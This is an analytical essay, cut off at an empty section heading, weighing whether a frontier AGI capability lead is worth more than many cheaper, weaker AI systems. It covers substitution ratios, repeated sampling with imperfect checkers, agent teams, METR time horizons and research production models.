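# Is a lead in artificial general intelligence worth more than many cheaper, faster, weaker systems?

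## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. AI companies in the United States and China are trying to build one, and many observers describe the effort as a race whose winner gains great power. They assume that the advantage comes from having the most capable system. A state or company could also seek an advantage by running many systems that are less capable but cheaper and faster.

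Suppose two countries have the same budget, and one runs the best AI system, which is slow and expensive. The other runs a system about a year behind that costs a fiftieth as much per task, so it can make fifty attempts at each problem or work on fifty times as many problems. If the work is reading insurance claims, the country with the cheaper system probably gets more done. But the extra attempts are worth nothing if the work is designing a weapon that the cheaper system could never design, however many times it tried. Most work that matters to a government or a company falls between these two cases, and people disagree about which one it is closer to.

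### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ mostly in how capable a system must be. Most of those in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, over a general range of work, with a degree of autonomy. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), requires the system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. An owner of AGI in this stricter sense leads in nearly every kind of thinking at once, whereas an owner of AGI in the looser sense could still lose to a rival's specialised system at a particular job. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI in either sense, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for an intellect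 much smarter than the best human minds.

A *capability lead* is how much more capable one side's best AI system is than its rival's. People measure it in tasks (what the better system can do and the other can't) or in months of progress (how long the rival needs to reach the point where the leader is now). A three-month lead covers more new tasks when progress is faster, so a lead can stay the same in months while growing in tasks. *Frontier models* are the most capable AI models at a given time, and a *weaker system* is one behind the frontier that costs less per task and usually answers faster. "Weaker" is relative to the frontier, so a model that falls behind it within a year can still write good software.

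*Inference compute* is the computing power that a side uses to run a trained model, as opposed to training one. It limits how many copies of a system the side can run at once and how many attempts it can make. Many chips can do either job, so a company that reserves chips for training its next model has fewer left to run the current one.

The *substitution ratio* is the number of weaker systems, or of their attempts, that it takes to do the work of one stronger system in a given use. Call it $n$. If the stronger system costs $C$ per task, each weaker attempt costs $c$, and picking the right answer out of the pile costs $k$, then the weaker systems are the cheaper option when

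$$n \cdot c + k < C$$

With invented prices of 10 dollars for the stronger system, 20 cents for each weaker attempt and 1 dollar for the picking, the break-even ratio is 45. At a ratio of 30 the weaker systems do the job for 7 dollars, and at a ratio of 200 they cost 41 dollars. For some tasks no number of attempts is enough, which makes $n$ infinite and the prices irrelevant. The cost of the *checker*, $k$, is easy to forget. A checker is any test, program or person that tells a correct result from a wrong one. Without a cheap checker, fifty answers with one good one among them may be of little use.

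A *decisive strategic advantage* is the most that a lead could bring. Bostrom introduced the phrase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a superiority large enough to give its holder, in the words that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, "complete world domination". Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes a narrower version that is easier to test. The holder must be able, acting alone, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it carries on developing, and it must plausibly have the political will to do so. Pimpale includes the will because a method that its owner would never use hardly counts as an advantage; a terrorist group might accept an engineered disease that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a democracy wouldn't. (A capability lead can of course fall a long way short of this and still be worth having.)

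### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book also provides terms for asking whether having more systems can make up for their being less capable. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his distinction between three ways a mind could be superior to a human one.

A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom wrote, in a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), that a mind sped up a million times could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, but numbers alone aren't enough. Under the definition Leo and Pablo give in *Collective superintelligence*, the group must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom had earlier written, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*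 (1998), that companies and the scientific community don't count as superintelligences, despite their many members. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can also carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't.

Cheap, fast systems offer speed, and large numbers of them offer the collective form. What people disagree about is how far these replace quality.

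An old argument holds that speed and numbers do little to make up for a weaker mind. An early transhumanist *FAQ* on superintelligence points out that no amount of speeding up turns a dog's brain into the equivalent of a human brain, though it adds that the line between a merely faster mind and a better one may not be clear-cut. Numbers have a further limit that speed lacks, because adding minds helps only with work that can be split into parts, and the parts then have to communicate. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet: a person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide allows one exception. Groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, so they can think of things that no single member would. Ten copies of the same model presumably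 get less of this benefit than ten different people do.

Bostrom thought that the three forms had different *direct* reach, meaning that each is good at different tasks, but the same *indirect* reach, because any of them could ultimately build the others. For example, a large enough crowd of ordinary minds could eventually invent a better mind. That is some comfort to a side that has only numbers, but in a contest its rival keeps advancing in the meantime.

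### The claims for a capability lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest claim in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he wrote that whoever leads on superintelligence "will have a decisive military advantage". He argues that superintelligence would give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human one, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in AI would therefore become a lead of decades in weapons. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, well dug in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition had a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition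 lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

He also finds it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive if there is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

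The Gulf War is decent evidence that a big enough gap in technology beats numbers. But the argument also needs an earlier step, that a lead of a year or two in AI becomes a lead of decades in the weapons soldiers actually have, and the war is no evidence for that. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the many frictions that could slow things down, but he thinks the margin is so large that they won't matter.

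Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the "dominance doctrine". In their description, the leader first uses AI to automate AI research, which keeps extending its lead, and then uses that lead to develop weapons. Some formal work assumes the doctrine's conclusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race, sets the runner-up's payoff at approximately zero. This value is an input, with a citation to Bostrom, so the model is not independent support for the doctrine's conclusion.

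Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, makes a more guarded argument, developed with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI might lead to the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon". His example is a capability so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. The argument depends on a threshold. An attack that disables nine-tenths of the enemy's cyber forces still leaves a tenth to retaliate with, so a system slightly short of the threshold could be worth far less than one slightly past it, and more copies of the weaker system may not make up the difference.

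### The claims for numbers and wide use

People who put less weight on the frontier hold two rather different views, and it's a mistake to lump them together.

One view is about mass, or strength in numbers. In the past, a side that relied on numbers in war had to spend more overall to make up for its worse equipment. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports that RAND researchers now argue AI-enabled robots could let a side field the bigger force at a lower total cost.

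The other view puts wide use of AI ahead of a lead in AGI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn want the United States to stop chasing a speculative AGI and put the AI it already has to work across government and industry, according to AllMind's summary of *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding holds that great powers rise more by spreading a technology through their economies than by inventing it. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* notes that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu have argued that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI. A commentary in *Asia Times* says China is following roughly the policy these writers recommend by rapidly deploying AI in factories, logistics, cities and schools.

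Mitre also gives this view some support. In the same testimony, he told the senators that, judging by the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough first.

Much of the value of a lead depends on whether adoption is the hard part. People who expect slow diffusion (the spread of a technology into everyday use) say that regulators, liability and the reorganisation of workplaces will hold AI back however capable it gets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records the reply that systems beyond AGI might overcome the obstacles to their own deployment, which would make past technologies a poor guide. If so, a large enough capability lead would also bring wide use, but otherwise a country could own the best model in the world and gain little from it.

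### A million programmers

Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers, "at the touch of a ..."

It's hard to say whether this is an example of quality or of quantity. No single programmer in it is superhuman. Large software companies already employ people that good, but none can hire a million more in an afternoon. The million copies are useful, though, only because the model has reached the standard of the top 1 percent, and a million copies of a model that writes broken code would be little help. Since software copies easily, once a system can do a job well, many copies can do it too, and a lead in capability becomes a lead in numbers. Aschenbrenner's billions of automated scientists are another example.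 Sulmeyer (2026) argues similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that AI will change cyber operations mainly by easing the shortage of experts, which has been the main limit on what those operations have achieved strategically so far.

The choice between quality and quantity is therefore partly a false one. It is still partly real, because the button in Mitre's example leaves out the inference compute needed to run a million copies. An owner with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between running fewer copies of the frontier model and more copies of a smaller one. Rivals also start with different stocks. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent, according to figures that Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, gives in *Foreign Affairs*. On those figures, if both sides gave the same share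 of their chips to inference, the Chinese systems would have to use less than a seventh as much compute per task as the American ones to complete more tasks, even before allowing for lower quality.

### What "worth more" can mean

A business usually cares about output per dollar. By that standard, a capability lead is worth paying for only where the substitution ratio is high enough that the inequality above favors the stronger system, and for a lot of routine work it won't be.

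When someone wants a result that nobody has ever achieved, such as a cure, a proof or a wonder weapon, price hardly matters. If no number of weaker systems can produce that result, the lead is worth as much as the result itself.

A state in a rivalry may care most about its edge over the other side. If both sides make the same enormous advance in the same month, they can both become richer without changing the balance between them. How long the edge lasts also matters. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, describes the first mover's advantage in cyber operations as "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. Only a decisive strategic advantage would stop the other side from catching up, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first to AGI would provide one.

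The same event can rate differently under these standards. Suppose a frontier model finds a serious flaw in software that a rival's army uses. If a weaker system would have found the flaw in 400 attempts for a fifth of the price, the frontier model was poor value per dollar. If the weaker system would never have found it, the frontier model did something otherwise impossible. If the rival's own model finds the flaw a week later and the rival repairs it, the advantage lasted a week, whatever the discovery cost.

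## When many cheap attempts can replace one strong system

The number of weak attempts needed to match a strong one depends largely on how long the task is and when someone checks the work. Both effects are easy to calculate for simple tasks.

Suppose a system completes a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and a failure on one attempt makes failure on the next no more likely. The chance that at least one of $m$ attempts succeeds is

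$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and fifty give a 99.5 percent chance. The first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

Length works in the opposite direction. If a task has $s$ steps, the system gets each step right with probability $r$, and one wrong step spoils the result, then a whole attempt succeeds with probability

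$$p = r^s$$

(The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production uses the same multiplication.)

Take two invented systems. The strong one gets 99 percent of steps right. The weak one gets 90 percent right and costs a fiftieth as much per run, so if a strong run costs 1 unit, a weak run costs 0.02. Assume for now that a free and perfect checker looks at the finished result and at nothing before it. The substitution ratio $n$ is the strong system's success rate divided by the weak system's:

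$$n = \left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^s = 1.1^s$$

Each extra step therefore raises the ratio by 10 percent. The weak system is cheaper as long as $n$ stays below 50, and it reaches 50 at

$$s = \frac{\ln 50}{\ln(0.99/0.90)} \approx 41 \text{ steps}$$

| Steps | Strong system succeeds | Weak system succeeds | Substitution ratio | Cost per success, strong | Cost per success, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
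| 10 | 90% | 35% | 2.6 | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| 41 | 66% | 1.3% | 50 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% | 117 | 1.65 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | 13,800 | 2.73 | 753 |

Cutting the weak system's price tenfold would help it less than halving its error rate. Lowering its price from a fiftieth of the strong system's to a five-hundredth would move break-even from 41 steps to 65. Raising its accuracy from 90 to 95 percent of steps, at the original price, would move break-even to 95 steps.

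The number of runs needed also varies widely around the average. At 50 steps the weak system needs 194 runs per success on average, but a user who buys 194 runs has only a 63 percent chance of getting one. A 95 percent chance takes 580 runs and costs 11.6 units, while four runs of the strong system give better odds for 4 units. However, a user with enough inference compute can do the 580 runs in parallel and wait no longer than for a single run.

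### Checking along the way

The result is very different if someone can check every step and have the system retry the ones it got wrong. The weak system then needs an average of 1.11 tries per step and the strong one 1.01, so the 50-step task costs 0.022 units with the weak system and 1.01 with the strong one. The weak system is about 45 times cheaper, and would still be at 500 steps, because each mistake is corrected before the next step.

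In practice, checks have a cost. The weak system needs about 56 checks in the 50-step task, one for each try. It still beats a strong system that gets only a final check if checking a step costs less than about 0.03 units, which is 1.5 times the strong system's cost per step. When only final results are checked, most of the checking cost falls on the weak system because it produces many more results. If checking a result costs as much as a weak run, the break-even task length drops from 41 steps to 34. If it costs a tenth of a strong run, the break-even length drops to 23.

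The table also assumes that a failed run costs as much as a successful one. Weak runs go wrong early, so they save the most if they stop at the first mistake. With early stopping, a success at 50 steps costs 0.77 units with the weak system and 1.31 with the strong one, and the weak system wins again even though nobody corrects anything. (Something still has to notice the mistake.)

### Repeated attempts in practice

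Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt per fault and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 percent. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults for less money than one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6 percent for about 11 dollars in total, compared with 26.7 percent for 51 dollars).

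The same figures show that the errors were far from independent. If each attempt had had a 15.9 percent chance of fixing any given fault, five attempts would have fixed 58 percent of the faults and 250 would have fixed practically all of them. The model actually needed 250 attempts to reach 56 percent. Some faults were easy for it and others were nearly impossible, so later attempts mostly repeated earlier failures.

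For a mixture of tasks, the formula applies to each task separately, and coverage is the average. If $p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$ and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^m\right]$$

However large $m$ gets, coverage can't rise above the share of tasks for which $p_i$ is greater than zero. Brown and colleagues found this limit in Pythia, a family of small models that they suspect had seen little code in training. All the Pythia models scored zero on a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, another small model, rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000 on the same set.

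Newer models also repeat their own failures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each model several times on the same task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

Extra money can also fail to help a weaker model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models up to 10,000 dollars per run to speed up the training of a small language model that human volunteers had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. By METR's very rough estimate, human contributors spend about 2,500 dollars per percentage point. The test gave little reason to expect that the older models would make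 progress with a larger budget, though they might have eventually.

When Brown and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models the same amount of computing power, the better choice depended on the task. The 8-billion-parameter model reached higher coverage on school mathematics and some formal proofs, but the 70-billion-parameter model was nearly always better for competitive programming.

### Imperfect checkers

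Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but someone still has to identify the right answer. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9 percent after 100 attempts per problem to 98.4 percent after 10,000. When Brown and colleagues selected answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored them, the largest improvement over that range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent of problems solved. Without a better way to check answers, the extra 9,900 attempts per problem helped very little.

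A checker that is merely good can also fail badly. In the 50-step example, suppose the final checker accepts every right result and also 1 percent of the wrong ones. The share of accepted results that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+0.01(1-p)}$$

About 99 percent of the strong system's accepted results are right, compared with 34 percent of the weak system's. The weak system produces 193 wrong results for every right one, and the checker passes about two of them. More attempts don't raise this share, since they add right and wrong results in the same proportion. For 99 percent of the weak system's accepted results to be right, the checker could pass only one in 19,000 wrong results. Using two independent checkers in sequence, each passing 1 percent of wrong results, would raise the share to 98 percent, but real checkers may well miss the same mistakes.

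Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this ceiling in real models. They had strong and weak models write short programs, kept the programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and then ran far more thorough hidden tests on them. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. More attempts won't let the weak model catch up if the strong model's single, unchecked attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers are. The worked example meets that condition, at 61 percent for the strong model and 34 percent for the weak one.

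They also accounted for the harm done by wrong answers. When accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. Easy problems get solved in the first few tries, so programs accepted later come increasingly from hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When mistakes were harmful enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

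How quickly this happened varied a lot between model families, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't identify why. Their experiments used simple programs and models that are now old, so the figure of five is mostly of historical interest. The ceiling doesn't depend on the models' age, because it follows mathematically whenever a checker accepts some wrong answers. Formal proofs have no such ceiling, because a proof-checking program accepts only valid ones.

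### Search in place of training

Board games don't have this problem, because the rules determine who won. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. A network trained with a tenth as much compute as another could play equally well if it used about 15 times as much compute to search during the game.

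Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. The result would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won, so that strength depended only on the number of draws. Jones acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence. The experiments used boards of at most nine by nine, which a program could master in about three hours on one graphics card, so they are weak evidence about what search can replace in the most advanced AI systems.

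Outside games, search needs another way to score its attempts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, generates many candidate programs and scores them with automatic tests.

### Teams of agents

Repeated attempts need no cooperation, but weak systems that divide one task among them do.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, with small teams of agents. It tested 260 configurations across nine models and six sets of tasks. Each team's total computing budget matched that of a single agent, so each team member could do less than an agent working alone.

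Teams did much better at financial analysis. A single agent succeeded 34.9 percent of the time, and a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. One member could read regulatory filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. Teams did worse on a planning task set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. The single agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, and every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. A single agent could craft one object in three short moves, but a team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, and used up its budget on messages. Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

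Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks, but this threshold is unreliable. On one set of office tasks, a single agent succeeded 62.9 percent of the time, and one kind of team still did slightly better. The study's statistical model accounts for only about 37 percent of the variation in performance on configurations that weren't used to fit it.

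The experiment also didn't test repeated attempts with a checker. In the worst teams on the planning task, agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without choosing among them.

A later experiment, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found a similar limit in web development. Each agent used the least text when about eight worked together. In larger teams, each agent used more, and total use kept rising. These figures don't measure whether the larger teams built better websites.

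### Time horizons and half-lives

METR has the best-known measurements of how AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on software tasks and, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

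*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. By early 2026 the horizon had become hard to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

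A 50 percent success rate is too low for a lot of work, so METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes and the 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. That amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals the 50 percent horizon.

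Ord's model is the chained-step formula in continuous form. In the worked example, the half-lives are 69 steps for the strong system and 6.6 for the weak one. Under this model, the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, systems reach 99 percent reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50 percent. A user with a good checker can discard failures and so work well beyond the 50 percent horizon, while a user without one may have to stay within the 99 percent horizon.

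Half-lives also give a break-even length for any two systems. If the weak system has half-life $h_w$, the strong one $h_s$, and a strong run costs $R$ times as much, then with a perfect and free final check the costs are equal at length

$$t = \frac{\log_2 R}{1/h_w - 1/h_s}$$

Lee puts GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours. If a GPT-5 run cost a fiftieth as much (an invented ratio) as a run of Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, GPT-5 would be cheaper per success on tasks of up to about 23 hours. At a tenth of the price, the limit would be 13 hours. These estimates are generous to GPT-5 because they depend on its failures being independent even on tasks several times longer than its horizon.

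The failure rate may not be constant either. Ord changed his mind in 2026, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. They would then succeed at very long tasks more often than the half-life model predicts, which seems to favor many cheap attempts.

Zhao objects that METR's curves can't show this. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest, nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier half. Its overall success rate then falls more and more slowly as tasks get longer, even though the failure rate within each task stays constant. If this explains METR's curves, the good odds on long tasks apply to the easy ones, and retrying the hard ones helps much less.

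Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If the failure rate were constant and the runs independent, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites a measurement by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was a bit over two-fifths, so the runs succeed or fail together more often than those assumptions predict. In Zhao's own analysis, no model's failure rate clearly declined within a task, and five frontier models showed some signs of a rising rate. The paper is a single-author preprint that relied heavily on AI assistants for the mathematics and code, and the data can't confirm its assumptions. But the objection to reading too much into the curve seems right even if the rest of the paper turns out to be wrong.

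The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold difference between two models' horizons may mean a small gap in capability or a large one.

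METR built its original tasks so that a program could score them, and repeated attempts work best on tasks of this kind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new tasks include longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real work tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

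### What favors numbers and what favors capability

Many weaker systems do best when results are easy to check, the work can be split into pieces, and attempts fail for different reasons. They suit formal proofs well, and also some bug-finding, where small models can test many suspected bugs against a running program. The last condition is the easiest for a user to get wrong, because a thousand copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. A mix of different models might share fewer.

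Capability matters more when each step depends on the last and nobody can judge the work until the end, if at all. It also matters more when there is only one chance. The formula for repeated attempts counts only the fee lost on each failure, but failed surgery can kill the patient and a failed surprise attack warns the enemy. In such cases the relevant figure is the success rate of a single attempt, which in the 50-step example is 61 percent for the strong system and half a percent for the weak one.

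A side that owns both systems can also have the weak one do the steps and the strong one check them. If each check were perfect and cost as much as having the strong system do the step, the 50-step task would cost 1.13 units, compared with 1.65 for the strong system with a free final check. A side with only the weak system has to find another checker.

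## Research and development

Large numbers of weak systems seem well suited to research, but extra researchers help only as far as they do different things. Someone has to make a discovery only once, and most failed attempts lose only the money spent on them, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. Two identical factories produce twice as much as one, while two teams that write the same paper have produced one paper.

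### Numbers and ability in one formula

Economists describe this with an *idea production function*, a formula for how quickly researchers make progress. Most AI versions descend from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. For $N$ researchers of ability $q$, a simple form is

$$\text{progress} \propto q \cdot N^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is 1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work, and it falls as they duplicate more. Tripling everyone's ability triples progress. Getting the same gain by adding researchers takes about four times as many if $\lambda = 0.8$, nine times as many if $\lambda = 0.5$, and about 39 times as many if $\lambda = 0.3$.

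This advantage for ability disappears if $q$ goes inside the power:

$$\text{progress} \propto (q \cdot N)^{\lambda}$$

Tripling ability is now worth exactly as much as tripling numbers, whatever $\lambda$ is. Putting $q$ inside treats an able researcher as several ordinary ones, who would duplicate each other's work, while putting it outside means that an able researcher gets more out of each piece of work without adding duplication. Jones's own model amounts to the inside version, because it adds up all research effort without distinguishing between kinds of researcher (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

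Data on past progress don't give a value for $\lambda$ either. If a field grows its staff and speeds up only a little, the new people may be duplicating work, or the easy ideas may have run out. Tadepalli shows that the available data can't distinguish these two causes. Published estimates therefore combine both effects into one number, the returns to software research, which is how many times AI's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Central estimates in his comparison run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Trammell suggests measuring duplication directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

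Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a third form, which gives ability an exponent of its own:

$$\text{effective researchers} = K \cdot C^{\gamma}$$

$K$ is inference compute and $C$ is capability, derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Existing estimates of $\gamma$ range from 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point on the index is equivalent to 16 to 35 percent more inference compute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the formula holds across that 16-point gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need between 11 and 120 times as much inference compute to do as much research as Claude Opus 4.8.

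That range is the nearest thing to a measured substitution ratio for AI research, but it's shaky. The value of $\gamma$ combines results from two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, and the formula assumes that the ratio is finite.

### Tasks that weaker systems can't do

Tadepalli thinks this assumption is implausible for AI research. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

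He divides research into tasks instead. An AI system can do some of them, and people have to do the rest. More copies of the system speed up only the tasks it can do, so the human tasks eventually hold everything up. If the system can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and has unlimited compute, the most research a lab can produce, as a multiple of what its human staff would produce alone, is

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

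Here $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If $\sigma$ is zero, tasks can't make up for each other at all. Tadepalli's baseline is 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy.

| Share of tasks the AI can do | Most research possible, $\sigma = 0.61$ | Most research possible, $\sigma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times | 2 times |
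| 75% | 35 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 366 times | 10 times |

Suppose two labs have equally large staffs. One has a system that can do half of all research tasks, and the other's system can do three-quarters. At the baseline value, the lab with the weaker system can never produce more than 5.9 times what its staff could produce alone, however many copies it runs. The lab with the stronger system passes that limit once its automated labor equals about five times its human staff.

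The ceiling depends heavily on $\sigma$, and nobody has a reliable value of $\sigma$ for AI research. Real systems also don't go from useless to fully able at a single point. Tadepalli still assumes that quantity can replace quality within a task, which he considers more reasonable than assuming it for research as a whole.

Unsolved mathematics may offer such tasks. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test of AI models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones that seemed important and difficult, and all were unsolved in August 2026. The models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language for proofs that a program can check. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of 300 dollars and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems,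 while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

A score of two to zero would be weak evidence by itself, but Epoch AI later ran Astra again with larger budgets and different setups. Including the original runs, Astra solved those two problems in all ten attempts, for $47 to $271 each. The other four models failed all eight of their attempts at the same problems, which suggests a real gap in capability.

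But eight failures don't show that the weaker models can't succeed. If they had a 10 percent chance on each attempt, all eight would fail 43 percent of the time. A solution would then cost about $3,000 on average, which is at least ten times the cost with Astra but still affordable for anyone who badly wanted the proof. Epoch AI would have to run the weaker models many more times to find out whether they can solve the problem at that higher cost or can't solve it at all.

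More attempts helped Astra only modestly. The original run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all of Astra's attempts, which brought the total solved to five. Astra's 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed.

By 29 October, however, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, including 12 that Astra had failed on, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which published more than 700 proofs produced with an unreleased model. That seems to favor the more capable model, but Epoch AI had noted in September that AI companies reveal little about how they get such results. Outsiders can't easily tell how much came from a better model and how much from more attempts.

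### The value of cheap failures

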